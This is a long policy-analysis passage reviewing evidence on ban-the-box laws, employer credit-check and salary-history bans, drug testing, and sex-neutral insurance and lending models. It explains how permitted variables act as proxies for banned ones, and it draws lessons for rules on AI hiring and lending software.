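The table allows a rough check on NELP's reading that employers acted as if more than half of young Black applicants had records. With the general rise subtracted, employers called back 9.7 percent of Black applicants. That is about 70 percent of the way from the 12.7 percent callback rate for Black men with clean records down to the 8.4 percent rate for those with convictions, as if employers believed 70 percent of Black applicants had a record. The same calculation for white applicants gives 2 percent. In the national survey that Agan and Starr use, 29.4 percent of young Black men without a degree had a conviction,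 against 24.7 percent of young white men. The 70 percent estimate is fragile, because it falls to 40 percent without the adjustment for the general rise, but employers' beliefs look exaggerated either way.

Employers' treatment of the GED also suggests that they relied on a racial stereotype and overlooked a better clue on the same form. In the survey, 43 percent of young men with a GED had a conviction by age 25, compared with 18 percent of those with a high school diploma. An employer trying to guess who had a record would have learned much more from the type of diploma than from race. Yet men with a GED got about as many callbacks as men with a diploma, and removing the box did not clearly change that.

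To estimate the laws' effect on real applicants, Agan and Starr applied the changes in the last column to the conviction rates in the survey. The estimated callback rate fell by 1.7 percentage points for Black men overall and rose by 1.1 points for white men. Black men with records gained, but they were too few, and gained too little, to offset the losses of those without. Black men as a group would have avoided a net loss only if about 70 percent of them had records.

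The calculation extrapolates far beyond the experiment's setting. Only about half of Black children in New Jersey's birth records had a distinctively Black first name, although employers can also guess race from an address or a school. Emsellem and Avery objected that fictitious applicants don't choose where to apply. The experiment also measures only the first step in hiring.

White applicants received 37 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants in New Jersey and 8 percent more in New York City, across all employers before and after the laws took effect. In the study's first draft, Agan and Starr found that stores in whiter neighborhoods favored white applicants more strongly. New Jersey's law hides an applicant's criminal record only until after the first interview, and New York City's is stricter. The laws seem to have widened the racial gap by a similar proportion in both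 places, but the separate estimates are too imprecise to show whether the stricter law widened it more.

### Fewer young Black men in work?

In *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"* (2018, published in a journal in 2020), Doleac and Hansen studied employment instead of callbacks. They used 2004 to 2014 data from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, and concentrated on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, because that group includes many people who have recently left prison. As in the callback experiment, the method was difference-in-differences, but here it compared places that had adopted a law with places that had not yet done so.

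"The Unintended Consequences of 'Ban the Box'" found that the laws reduced the employment of young Black men without college degrees by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1 percent. Out of 100 such men, about 67 would have had jobs without a law and about 63 with one. Employment of young Hispanic men without college degrees fell by 2.3 points, though the evidence for that is weaker.

Several details fit the theory that employers were guessing who had a criminal record. Older Black men without degrees, who are less likely to have recently left prison, became more likely to have a job. An employer who simply disliked Black workers would have had no reason to hire these older men instead. As Doleac and Hansen expected, the losses were smaller where Black people made up more of the population and larger when national unemployment was high.

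The size of the effect is harder to accept. *Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024) reports that hardly any laws covered private employers before 2010 and that their number rose significantly only from 2014. Doleac and Hansen were therefore mostly measuring laws on government hiring. If seven of the 67 men with jobs worked for a state or local government that a law covered, a loss of 3.4 jobs would mean that the laws eliminated half of those seven jobs. The effect could have spread if private firms copied the governments, and some probably did. In an experiment from 2007 and 2008, 80 percent of employers used the box, against about a third in Agan and Starr's sample, and Agan and Starr suspect that the campaign and the growing number of laws persuaded national chains to drop it. But a national chain that drops the box also drops it in places without a law, which would make the two groups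 of places more alike and the measured effect smaller.

The two studies overlap too little to show that the change in callbacks carried through to hiring, although Doleac and Hansen present their result as evidence that it did. Their household data end in 2014, and the New Jersey and New York City laws, which covered private employers, took effect in 2015, so either study could be right or wrong regardless of the other.

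The economists Anne Burton and David Wasser then found that some of the laws in Doleac and Hansen's data had been miscoded. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, they corrected the errors and repeated the analysis. The loss still appeared in the Current Population Survey, but there was no significant effect in the American Community Survey, another government household survey with a much larger sample.

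Doleac and Hansen preferred the smaller survey because the larger one changed its employment questions in 2008, and they reported that the larger survey also showed losses when they used only its later years. With the laws coded correctly, Burton and Wasser found no significant effect in the larger survey. They also found that differences in sample makeup and weighting do not explain why the surveys disagree, and that how often each survey collects data explains little of the difference. The larger survey has enough respondents to detect a loss as large as the one in the smaller survey, so the absence of one there is evidence against a loss that large, although nobody has explained why the two disagree.

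Kaestner and Wang used the smaller survey again and added data through 2019, when 68 percent of young men without degrees lived somewhere with some kind of ban-the-box law. For 2004 to 2014, they found a fall of three to four percentage points in the employment of young Black men without degrees, close to Doleac and Hansen's estimate. For 2014 to 2019, they found a rise of two points. Over the whole period, the laws had no statistically significant effect on this group, or on young white or Hispanic men.

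Kaestner and Wang suggest that lower unemployment in the later years may explain the reversal, or that the early loss may never have been real. That loss came mainly from laws that covered only state employees, and they consider such a large effect from those laws "arguably implausible". They also found that laws on public hiring did not change how many young Black men held government jobs. If Black men had lost thousands of jobs because of those laws, the losses should have shown up in government jobs first.

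That test is the strongest reason to doubt the 3.4-point figure, but the null result for the whole period has weaknesses too. The estimate for all years is a fall of two points, which would be a serious loss if accurate, but the data can't distinguish it from zero. Kaestner and Wang also had to assign many local laws to whole metropolitan areas, so they counted some men as covered who were not, which makes a real effect look smaller.

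Some research points to gains. The economists Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger found that after the laws, employment rose in high-crime neighborhoods, where many residents have records, relative to low-crime neighborhoods in the same cities. Doleac and Hansen object that the neighborhoods' residents may have changed over the years and that the comparison does not account for age, education or race. An influx of better-educated residents, for example, would raise a neighborhood's employment without helping anyone with a record.

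Shoag and Veuger also studied job advertisements and found that employers asked for more education and experience after the laws. This substitution differs from the one in the callback experiment, where employers gave no more weight to the type of diploma. Both findings can be true because an employer can raise its stated requirements without changing how it compares two men who meet them. Shoag and Veuger found that Black men gained overall and that women, especially Black women, lost. Black women are less likely than Black men to have a record, so the end of the box did little to help them, while a new experience requirement would hurt them. The finding about men conflicts with Doleac and Hansen's, although Shoag and Veuger looked at a different group, working-age men of all education levels.

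### Did people with records get jobs?

A law that harmed some Black men might still be worth having if it helped people with convictions a lot. The household surveys don't record convictions, so researchers have had to find other data to measure the effect on that group.

*Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?* (Rose, 2021) linked earnings records in Washington State to the court records of roughly 300,000 people. Three years after a first conviction, earnings had fallen by about 30 percent, partly because people moved from shops and health care into worse-paid work in food service and waste management. This was a clear problem for a ban-the-box law to address.

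Seattle's law took effect in November 2013. It covers public and private employers, forbids questions about criminal records until after an initial screening, and requires a legitimate business reason for rejecting someone over a record. To look for its effects, Rose compared the county around Seattle with other urban parts of the state, people released from prison to the Seattle area with those released elsewhere, and people on probation in the city with those on probation elsewhere. None showed a consistent improvement. The comparison of released prisoners was precise enough to detect a change in employment of less than one percentage point.

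Rose does not blame a lack of enforcement, since the city opened 184 inquiries into employers by the end of 2015 and most investigations ended in settlements. He suggests that employers still checked records before hiring, or that people with convictions were already applying to employers that did not mind. In a survey of 507 firms that he cites, 48 percent asked about convictions on the application, but most said they had rejected no more than 5 percent of applicants because of a conviction. He also points out that people who would later commit felonies earned about $900 a month three years before their first conviction. Something other than a conviction was already keeping their pay low, and hiding the conviction does not address it.

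The results were worse in Massachusetts. According to Rose, the economists Osborne Jackson and Bo Zhao found that a 2010 reform there lowered the employment of people with records by 2.4 percentage points and their earnings by $300 a quarter. Jackson and Zhao suggest that people with records held out for better jobs once they expected fairer treatment. That might explain a temporary fall in employment, but it would be an odd reason for earnings to stay low. Jackson and Zhao compared these people with others who would get a record later, whose earnings were already following a different trend, so they had to correct for the difference statistically.

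Using a national survey that asks about convictions, the economist Terry-Ann Craigie (2020) estimated that the laws raised public-sector employment among people with records by 4 to 18 percent, as summarized in *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?* (Weiss, Dawson and colleagues, 2025). This is compatible with Kaestner and Wang's finding that government jobs for young men did not grow, since people with records may have taken jobs that would otherwise have gone to people without them. If so, the laws did roughly what their supporters wanted in the public sector, which they covered first.

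Weiss and colleagues had hiring data from inside an employer, which the other researchers lacked. The University of Texas Medical Branch, a public hospital and medical school, removed the criminal-history question from its forms in September 2014 and told interviewers not to ask it. It also set rules for the background check that followed a conditional offer. Officials had to consider each case individually and could withdraw the offer only over an offense relevant to the job. Violent and sexual offenses still ruled out nearly every applicant who had committed one.

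Weiss and colleagues followed almost 23,000 applications that reached the background check between 2012 and 2018. After the change, people with records were no more likely than before to get a conditional offer or to pass the background check that followed. People with convictions for drunk driving became slightly less likely to get an offer. Managers probably weren't secretly asking about records, because the offenses whose offer rates fell were not always the ones the employer disliked most when it could see them. Weiss and colleagues think managers relied more on their impression of an applicant's personality, which may correlate with some offenses more than with others.

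This is the best evidence that a decision can move to a middle stage, after the application form and before the background check, where nobody outside the firm can observe it. It comes from a single employer whose applicants were better educated than average. The new policy applied to everyone at once, so there is no comparison group, and the data do not include race. But the employer had adopted the policy voluntarily and written careful rules for it, and even under these favorable conditions, people with criminal records gained nothing measurable.

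### Why callbacks changed more than employment

Agan and Starr found a large racial gap in callbacks, while Kaestner and Wang found no clear effect on employment. Both findings can be right, and the simplest reason is that only about a third of the applications in Agan and Starr's experiment went to stores that removed the box because of the law.

A young Black man without a record might apply for 30 jobs, ten of them at stores that remove the box. Each of those ten has a 12.7 percent chance of calling him back before the law and a 9.7 percent chance afterwards. The other 20 stay at 9.4 percent. If the stores decide independently, his chance of at least one callback falls from 96 to 95 percent. If he applies for ten jobs, three of them at stores that remove the box, it falls from 67 to 63 percent. Real employers' decisions are not independent because they look at the same work history, and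 someone whom many of them pass over would lose more. Still, a fall of about a quarter in one set of callbacks can become a much smaller fall in the chance of finding work. The household surveys have to detect that smaller change among men who were mostly not looking for a job that month.

Later background checks explain why people with records gained so little, and they may also have reduced the harm to others. A store that calls back a white applicant with a conviction and then rejects him after the check still has a post to fill, so it may call a Black applicant it had passed over. The racial gap would then be smaller in hires than in callbacks. This would not happen if the store had already found enough other white applicants, and nobody has followed the same vacancies from callback to hire to see which outcome is more common.

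A ban-the-box law can help people with records, or push employers toward guessing who has one, only where employers obey it. The chains Agan and Starr studied mostly complied, and under 4 percent of their applications still included the question after the laws took effect. Large chains have lawyers and standard forms, which make compliance easier. Kaestner and Wang cite a 2016 survey of businesses around Minneapolis and St. Paul that found 21 percent still asking the question illegally. Another 23 percent had replaced it with a notice that they would run a background check, which may deter people with records nearly as much as the box did. Kaestner told HR Dive, a trade publication, that state agencies generally don't audit employers and leave it to applicants to learn about the law and complain.

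The state of the job market probably also matters. Doleac and Hansen found the largest losses when unemployment was high, and Kaestner and Wang found that the loss turned into a gain as unemployment fell. One good estimate of these laws' effect would therefore not be enough to predict their effect in the next recession.

Most of this evidence fits the view that ban-the-box laws led private chains to call back fewer young Black men with clean records, but that the effect on these men's employment was too small or too variable for the surveys to measure reliably. Doleac and Hansen's estimate of a 3.4-point drop in employment is hard to reconcile with this view, because it is larger than the callback results would suggest and comes from laws that covered far fewer jobs. There is also little evidence that the laws helped people with convictions get jobs outside government. Legislators who want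 to help them have reason to look beyond the application form, for instance at the risk of negligent-hiring lawsuits, which employers often give as their main reason for checking records.

### From application forms to AI tools

The finding most relevant to AI rules is that obeying a narrow rule can hurt the people it was meant to help. The racial gap in callbacks opened at the stores that complied, even though racial discrimination was already illegal. A law that bars a hiring program from using one input should therefore include some check on whom the employer selects.

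A program may replace a missing signal differently from a manager. The managers in the experiment guessed from race and ignored the GED, which was the better clue. A program trained on data about which workers turned out to have records would probably do the reverse and mark down applicants with a GED, because the GED is the better predictor in those data. Black applicants might then lose less, and people who left high school early would lose more. But a program trained on managers' past callbacks could pick up their stereotype. The experiment can't show which would happen, because that depends on what the developer trained the program to predict.

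Many AI rules also work differently from ban-the-box laws, which take information away from a manager who still makes the decision. An employer required to audit its hiring software may instead go back to human recruiters. No ban-the-box study measures the effect of that switch, and estimates of what happens when managers can't see criminal records are little help in comparing managers with software when both can see everything. The closest parallel to ban-the-box is a rule that forbids a program to use a particular fact about applicants.

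Student assistants could tell whether an employer had complied with a ban-the-box law by opening its website, yet about a fifth of the businesses around Minneapolis kept the question about criminal records. An applicant can't see whether a program has ranked a résumé, so without inspections, employers would probably quietly ignore a law on such programs more often than they ignored ban-the-box laws. The law might then do little to push employers toward worse proxies, but also little good.

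Agan and Starr suggest that employers hide names, and other details that reveal race without bearing on the job, along with criminal records. Software could make this easier, because a program can hide the names on every application with almost no extra work, while a manager with paper forms has to rely on someone else to black them out. Schools and neighborhoods would still reveal some applicants' race, and Agan and Starr regard the effect on hiring as an open question.

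The timing of a law also affects whether researchers can measure its effects. New Jersey passed its law in August 2014 and brought it into force in March 2015, and New York City's took effect that October. Those delays gave Agan and Starr time to send thousands of applications while the box was still legal. Legislators regulating hiring software could leave a similar gap and publish a list of which employers the rule covers and from what date. Burton and Wasser had to correct the record of who was covered years later, and their corrections eliminated the effect in one of the two surveys.

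## What replaced other banned signals in hiring, insurance and lending

When a law forbids a program to use some fact about people, the developer will usually refit it on the facts that remain, and these take over part of the banned fact's work. The algebra is short. Suppose an outcome depends on two signals, x and z:

outcome = βx + γz

The weights β and γ measure how much each signal matters when the other stays fixed. If a law bans z and the developer refits the model on x alone, the weight on x becomes

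β + γδ

where δ is the average rise in z when x rises by one unit. Economists call the extra term, γδ, omitted-variable bias. It disappears only if z never mattered to the outcome or if x and z are unrelated.

### How a permitted signal picks up a banned one's weight

Suppose a car insurer pays £400 a year in claims for each driver, plus £50 if the driver is a plasterer and £200 if the driver is a man. Half of the drivers are men and a tenth are plasterers. Men make up 95 percent of the plasterers and 45 percent of the other drivers, so δ is 0.5. If the insurer is banned from using sex to set prices, its surcharge for plasterers rises from £50 to £50 + £200 × 0.5, or £150, even if nobody at the insurer intends it.

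The ban still achieves most of what its supporters want, reducing the average extra amount men pay compared with women from £209 to £27. But a female plasterer's premium rises from £450 to £640, although she is no more likely to crash than before.

In a linear model like this one, the share of the men's £200 surcharge that comes back equals the share of the variation in sex that the remaining signals explain. Being a plasterer explains only 9 percent of that variation, so £18 comes back. The other £9 of the gap is the genuine extra cost of plasterers. An insurer that also knows each driver's car, mileage and shopping habits can guess sex much more accurately, and if it could guess perfectly, the whole £200 would come back.

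*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes a way to prevent this. The developer first fits the model with the banned signal included, so that each other signal's weight reflects only its own effect. The developer then makes predictions as if everyone had the population average of the banned signal. In the example, the insurer learns the true weights of £50 for plasterers and £200 for men, treats every driver as half male, and charges £500, plus £50 for plasterers.

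| Driver | Price using sex | Price after dropping sex and refitting | Price with sex averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male plasterer | £650 | £640 | £550 |
| Female plasterer | £450 | £640 | £550 |
| Man in another job | £600 | £490 | £500 |
| Woman in another job | £400 | £490 | £500 |

Pope and Sydnor tried the method on data from an American system that predicts which unemployed people will need help finding work. They found that the method removes proxy effects and predicts better than a rule that bans every contentious variable.

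Averaging puts an insurer at a competitive disadvantage, however. Plasterers cost £640 each on average but pay £550, and the other drivers cover the loss by paying £10 more than they cost. A rival that simply drops sex and refits its model can offer those other drivers £490, leaving the first insurer with the plasterers. Insurers are unlikely to adopt averaging unless their competitors have to as well.

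Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, favor the method but list other difficulties. A firm has to collect the sensitive trait to average it out, and may be tempted to use the trait after learning how well it predicts. Opponents could challenge a law requiring the method on the grounds that it forces private firms to classify people by race or sex. Regulators may lack the expertise to check firms' work.

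Two law professors use the term proxy discrimination narrowly, for cases where a neutral-looking fact is useful to a firm partly because it stands in for a protected trait. They imagine a life insurer whose program charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for Black Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which raise the risk of some cancers. Membership would predict claims because members are more likely to carry the variants, so it would be a proxy for genes. It would probably not be a proxy for race, even though mainly Black customers would pay the higher prices.

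*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes how to test for proxy discrimination by adding the banned trait to the model and seeing whether the weight on the suspected proxy falls. In the insurance example, adding sex cuts the plasterer surcharge from £150 to £50, so two-thirds of it was a proxy for sex. Prince and Schwarcz argue that banning the obvious proxies is less useful, because a program with enough data will find less obvious ones. They prefer to make firms give a plausible causal explanation for the variables that matter most. A life insurer that scores photographs could explain why baggy eyes predict an early death, since they suggest a lack of sleep, but not why a hairstyle does.

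### Credit checks

Almost half of American employers have used credit reports to screen applicants. Critics say that the reports contain errors, count medical debts or divorce against people, and have no proven link to job performance. Washington State restricted the practice in 2007, and about ten states had followed by the mid-2010s, mostly with exemptions for finance and other sensitive jobs.

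Ballance, Clifford and Shoag, in *No More Credit Score*, a revision of a 2016 paper by Clifford and Shoag, studied bans on employer credit checks. They used the average credit scores of census tracts (small neighborhoods) and records of where each tract's residents worked to compare people from the same neighborhood who worked in places with and without a ban. In tracts with an average score below 620, employment rose by 3.7 to 7.5 percent. The gains were largest in government, followed by transportation and warehousing, and came in relatively well-paid jobs. Employment did not change in finance, which the bans usually exempt, and this makes it more likely that the bans caused the gains.

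Employers replaced credit reports with education and experience requirements. Ballance and colleagues found in 74 million online job advertisements that a larger share of jobs in areas with low credit scores began to require a college degree and previous experience. Relative employment fell in tracts with average scores between 630 and 650, where many residents presumably had credit reports good enough to pass a check but lacked the qualifications employers now wanted. People under 22, who have had little time to gain experience, also did relatively worse. Unemployment among Black people of prime working age rose by one percentage point relative to unemployment among white people.

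A rise in required qualifications would explain some of that last result, and Bartik and Nelson (2025) offer another explanation in *Deleting a Signal*. They found that the bans cut Black job-seekers' rate of finding work by three percentage points. Black workers who were hired became four percentage points more likely to lose the job involuntarily, which suggests that employers were making worse hiring choices. Bartik and Nelson attribute both effects mainly to interviews and other remaining screening tools, whose errors have a standard deviation about 60 percent higher for Black applicants than for white ones.

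In the standard model of statistical discrimination, a white applicant's interview gets a weight of 0.50 if its noise has the same variance as skill. If the noise in a Black applicant's interview has a 60 percent higher standard deviation, its variance is 2.56 times as large, and the interview gets a weight of 1/(1 + 2.56), or 0.28. Adding a credit report that is as precise for both groups as the white applicant's interview raises the total weight on applicants' own information to 0.67 for the white applicant and 0.58 for the Black one. A ban on credit reports returns the weights to 0.50 and 0.28. A strong Black applicant therefore loses much more of the chance to stand out than a strong white applicant, even if Black applicants have worse credit on average.

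The assumption that credit reports are equally precise for everyone is probably wrong. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) found that credit scores predict default less precisely for historically under-served groups, mostly because people in those groups have short or thin credit files. Bartik and Nelson's explanation still holds if credit reports are less noisy than interviews for Black applicants, but the noisier the reports are, the smaller the loss from banning them.

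Other economists found large gains for the people the laws were meant to help. *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?* (Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison, 2021) used a government survey that followed households from 2008 to 2013 and asked whether they had failed to meet essential expenses. Among unemployed people who had failed to meet them, a ban raised the rate of finding a job by 28 percent. They found work about seven weeks sooner and earned about $3,700 more as a result. They also kept their new jobs longer than financially distressed people hired in states without bans, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the bans left employers unable to judge applicants. The gain appeared only after the bans began and only for people looking for the kinds of job the bans covered.

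The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different people. Friedberg and colleagues had too few Black job-seekers in the states with bans to measure the effect on them. When they applied the definitions from the survey Bartik and Nelson used, their estimate moved toward Bartik and Nelson's negative one. They also found no change in overall employment. Financially distressed people made up 28 percent of their sample, so if these people had found jobs at the same rate as everyone else before the bans, a fall of about 11 percent in everyone else's rate would cancel the gain. Friedberg and colleagues could not rule out such a loss.

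Some employers may have responded to bans on credit checks by hiring less. In *Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets*, Cortés, Glover and Tasci compared covered occupations with exempt ones in the same county and found that advertised vacancies fell by 5.5 percent in the covered occupations. The fall was larger for low-skill jobs and in counties where many people had poor credit. Employers can choose applicants on other grounds or not advertise the job, and an analysis of who gets hired from a given pool of applicants will miss the second response.

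### Drug tests

If removing a signal can hurt a group whose other signals are noisy, adding a precise one should help it. Drug testing by American employers is a good test of this, since many people expected it to reduce Black employment. Wozniak (2015), in *Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment*, estimated the effects of testing from differences in when states passed laws for and against it. Laws that encouraged testing raised Black employment in the industries that test by 7 to 30 percent, and Black workers' relative wages by 1.4 to 13 percent. Low-skilled Black men gained most.

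Drug tests seem to have corrected a mistaken belief among employers. Hiring managers thought that Black applicants were likelier to use drugs, but in the survey data that Wozniak cites, 12 percent of Black respondents and 13 percent of white ones reported using them, according to Chicago Policy Review's *The Results Are In* (2013). Where employers did not test, they appear to have hired white women instead of Black workers. A negative test let a Black applicant prove the manager wrong, as a clean criminal record does when an employer can see it.

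The ranges are wide. Wozniak told Mic, for its article *New Study Finds Unlikely Beneficiaries of Drug Testing*, that the overall employment rate of Black men did not change in the states that encouraged testing. The gain came from Black men moving from worse jobs into better ones, because the firms that test tend to be larger and pay more. Other workers must have lost some of those jobs, including people who failed the test and, apparently, some white women. The states that passed such laws may also have differed from the others in ways that affected Black employment.

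A legislature could reasonably have guessed that banning drug tests would protect Black applicants, but the ban might well have hurt them. That result depends on Black and other applicants using drugs at nearly the same rate. A test for something that really is much more common in one group would correct fewer mistakes and reject more of that group's members.

### Salary history

Many employers used to ask applicants what they earned in their last job and base the offer on the answer. Equitable Growth's *Disclosing salary history perpetuates past discrimination* points out that this practice carries past underpayment into the next job. By early 2022, 21 states had barred employers from asking, according to NBER's *How Knowledge of Salary History Affects Wage Offers and Hiring* (2022). Applicants may still volunteer the figure.

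That exception could undo the ban. Suppose four applicants earned $50,000, $60,000, $70,000 and $80,000, and the employer assumes that anyone who doesn't disclose their salary earned the average, $65,000. The two best-paid applicants gain by disclosing. The employer then assumes that anyone still silent earned about $55,000, so the applicant who earned $60,000 discloses too. Only the worst-paid applicant is left, and the employer can infer that salary without asking.

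In *Salary History and Employer Demand*, Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2025) had several hundred recruiters evaluate more than 2,000 job applications, and randomly varied whether the form asked for salary history and whether the candidate gave it. Each extra dollar that a candidate disclosed raised the recruiters' salary offers and their estimate of the candidate's other options. Recruiters inferred that candidates who stayed silent were of lower quality and had weaker bargaining positions. This is the same inference that makes disclosure unravel in the example.

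Agan and colleagues reported in a 2024 version of their paper that recruiters penalized women less than men for not disclosing their salaries. If women are underpaid and employers infer less from their silence, a woman gains more from staying silent than a man with the same salary. The evidence on how recruiters treat men's and women's disclosures is less settled. In a 2023 draft, Agan and colleagues wrote that recruiters treated the extra pay that men earn as a weaker sign of quality, but in the published article they reported that recruiters respond similarly to an extra dollar from either sex.

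Studies of actual pay have been more favorable to salary history bans than studies of employment have been to bans on credit checks. Early work, including a 2020 paper by the economists Hansen and McNichols, found that salary history bans narrowed pay gaps by gender and race. These results suggest that most applicants did not disclose their past salary and that employers had no good substitute for it. One likely reason employers lacked a substitute is that recruiters in one experiment saw past salary more as a sign of a candidate's competing offers than of ability. A degree or a skills test can replace a signal of ability, but nothing else on an application form reveals the lowest offer someone would accept. The bans therefore took away a bargaining advantage more than a means of choosing workers, which benefited applicants.

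Bans on asking applicants about their salary history may work less well over time if volunteering it becomes normal. Many applicants stay silent in the first few years, and the penalty for silence should grow as fewer do so.

### Insurance prices and the sex of the driver

EU law required equal treatment of men and women in insurance but let member states exempt prices based on risk statistics. Every member state had allowed insurers to use sex in pricing life insurance, according to the European Commission (2011). Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer group, challenged the exemption, and on March 1, 2011 the EU's top court ruled that states could not keep it indefinitely. European insurers lost sex as a pricing signal when the exemption ended on December 21, 2012.

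Some lines of insurance faced large price changes. Life Insurance International reported a forecast, commissioned by German insurers, that term life insurance would cost a 40-year-old woman at least 30 percent more and that a 65-year-old man would get about 5 percent less income from an annuity. In British car insurance, the average comprehensive policy cost men £728 and women £655, according to figures the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2011) published on the day of the ruling. A study for the British insurers' trade body, ABI (2010), had already warned that removing sex from the calculation would not necessarily make prices neutral between men and women.

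Car insurers still had many other facts they could use to set prices. Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, examined quotes for six occupations, including civil engineers and plasterers, who are mostly men, and dental nurses and social workers, who are mostly women. *Study finds that men still pay more than women for motor insurance* (Yikinews, 2016) reports his finding that some insurers were still giving women better prices indirectly, by pricing on occupation. McDonald considers this a breach of the equality rules. The law firm Pinsent Masons had warned insurers that relying more on occupation or type of car could be unlawful indirect discrimination.

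The rating agency Fitch disagreed that occupation stood in for sex. It argued in Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance* that insurers have long used occupation because it reveals how and when people drive. In a 2011 survey, harbor pilots, who are mostly men, got lower quotes than nurses, who are mostly women. Mobile disco owners paid the most, probably because they drive late at night.

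Those quotes can't settle the dispute because they come from before the ban, when insurers could still price on sex. An insurer that already knows a driver's sex has no reason to infer it from the driver's job, so the weight on occupation is β alone. By the algebra, this weight should change by γδ after the ban. The useful evidence is therefore how much the price gap between male and female occupations changed around December 2012, compared with the change in other prices.

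The first quotes after the ban may show such a change. According to Actuarial Post's *'Unfair' insurance Christmas present from EU*, student nurses, 90 percent of whom are women, could expect to pay the same as before or in some cases less, although the ban should have raised prices for women as a group. In the example with the plasterers, an insurer that priced each job separately would charge £420 for a job with 90 percent women and no extra risk, close to the £400 it charged women when it could use sex. But car insurance was getting cheaper for everyone at the time, so some of the effect on nurses' prices may have had nothing to do with their occupation.

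Men in Britain still often get higher car insurance quotes than women. Which?'s *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms* quotes the head of a price-comparison site, who attributes this to differences in occupation, mileage, claims and convictions. Men are twice as likely as women to have one of the more severe driving convictions. If a drunk-driving conviction would predict crashes equally well among men alone, an insurer that charges more for it is not using it as a proxy for sex in Prince and Schwarcz's sense. Occupation probably works partly as a proxy for sex and partly as a predictor of crashes in its own right, and an outsider who sees only quotes cannot separate the two.

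If insurers did shift weight to occupation, women in male-dominated jobs lost most, because they lost their lower price for being women and now pay as if they drove like their colleagues. Men in female-dominated jobs gained, and women in mixed occupations paid more, as the ruling intended. Prices may also have risen for both sexes in some lines of insurance. Schanze's *Injustice by Generalization* cites a January 2013 German newspaper report on the new tariffs, with a headline that translates as "More expensive for all".

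### Lending models that leave out ethnicity or gender

Researchers can study lending more directly because they can train the same model with and without a banned trait. In *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, Tenev (2024) took about two million mortgage applications from 2018 and randomly changed approvals to denials for Hispanic and Latino applicants until their denial rate doubled from 9.5 to about 19 percent. He then trained a machine-learning model to copy the altered decisions without using ethnicity as an input.

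The model still denied 17.3 percent of Hispanic and Latino applicants, so about four-fifths of the added gap remained. It had learned to use variables such as location, income and property type as signs of the applicants whom the imaginary loan officers had rejected. The remaining share of the gap is much higher than the 9 percent in the car insurance example, partly because this model had more variables and probably also because a lender's cutoff turns small differences in scores into refusals.

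Pope and Sydnor's averaging reduced the figure to 13.5 percent without making the model less accurate. Another method, which penalizes the model during training when its predictions reveal ethnicity, reduced it to 10.9 percent. But that model was much worse at identifying the applicants whom the real lenders had denied, and it denied more of the applicants they had approved.

Which remedy works also depends on how the lenders discriminated. In a second simulation, Tenev had the imaginary lenders reject people in the most heavily Hispanic neighborhoods, whatever their ethnicity. Giving each applicant the better of the two predictions for Hispanic and non-Hispanic people had worked well before, but here it left two-thirds of the unjust denials of Hispanic applicants uncorrected. Averaging worked much better, but only because Tenev knew to average over the applicant's county as well as ethnicity.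 A real lender does not know which of its past decisions were biased or why.

In Tenev's simulations, ethnicity affected the old decisions but had nothing to do with whether people deserved a loan. A different problem arises when the banned trait predicts repayment and the protected group is the better risk. Suppose equal numbers of men and women with the same income and credit history apply for loans, and 10 percent of the men and 6 percent of the women would default. If the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 7 percent, it will approve the women when it can see gender, but when it can't, it will estimate everyone's risk at 8 percent and refuse them all.

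Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, used a large public data set from a global online lender to simulate three kinds of law: one that lets lenders collect gender and use it in the model, one that lets them collect it but not use it, and one that forbids collecting it. Leaving gender out increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced profit. Ovchinnikov (2022), in *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*, concludes that lenders should collect protected traits responsibly and that lawmakers should update the rules to allow it.

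The cause of the harm in the machine-learning models differed slightly from the one in the algebra. Without gender, the developer's automated steps for building and selecting variables chose a different set, which served women worse. Kelley and colleagues could reduce the harm by rebalancing the training data between men and women or by estimating applicants' gender, but a lender needs some information on gender to do either.

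*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) used loan records from a large American lending platform whose models exclude race and gender. The underwriting model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers, so leaving out both traits hurt one protected group and gave the other somewhat better terms than its repayment record would have earned it. Adding race and gender to the model would correct both errors, but many people who want fairer loans for women would object to worse terms for Black borrowers. These findings come from simulations on one lender's data, and a working lender might adapt in ways the simulations leave out.

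Letting lenders use gender also has risks that don't show up in a simulation by careful researchers. In MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019), the law professor Andrew Selbst warned that this would let bad actors use race and gender to discriminate in ways that are very hard to police. He also worried about harm to trans and nonbinary applicants. A rule that lets lenders collect the trait and average it out, but not use it to decide on individuals, reduces the risk of discrimination by bad actors. But it leaves women with the group's average risk, the outcome that hurt them in the example above.

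For some borrowers, better data may matter more than which traits lenders are allowed to use. Blattner and Nelson estimate that if credit scores were as precise for disadvantaged groups as for others, the gaps in mortgage approval would shrink by about half. Lenders could make scores somewhat more precise by adding rent and utility payments, which many thin credit files lack, but this would require more monitoring of poorer people's finances.

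### Where substitution was strong

Substitution was strongest where the remaining data held much of the banned signal's information. A mortgage model could reconstruct most of a simulated bias from ordinary underwriting variables, and a car insurer can learn a lot about a driver's sex from a job title. Substitution seems to have been weaker for past salary, from which recruiters mainly learned about an applicant's other options. Before banning a signal, a legislature can estimate how much substitution to expect by testing how well the permitted variables predict that signal. These predictions will usually improve each year because firms keep collecting more data.

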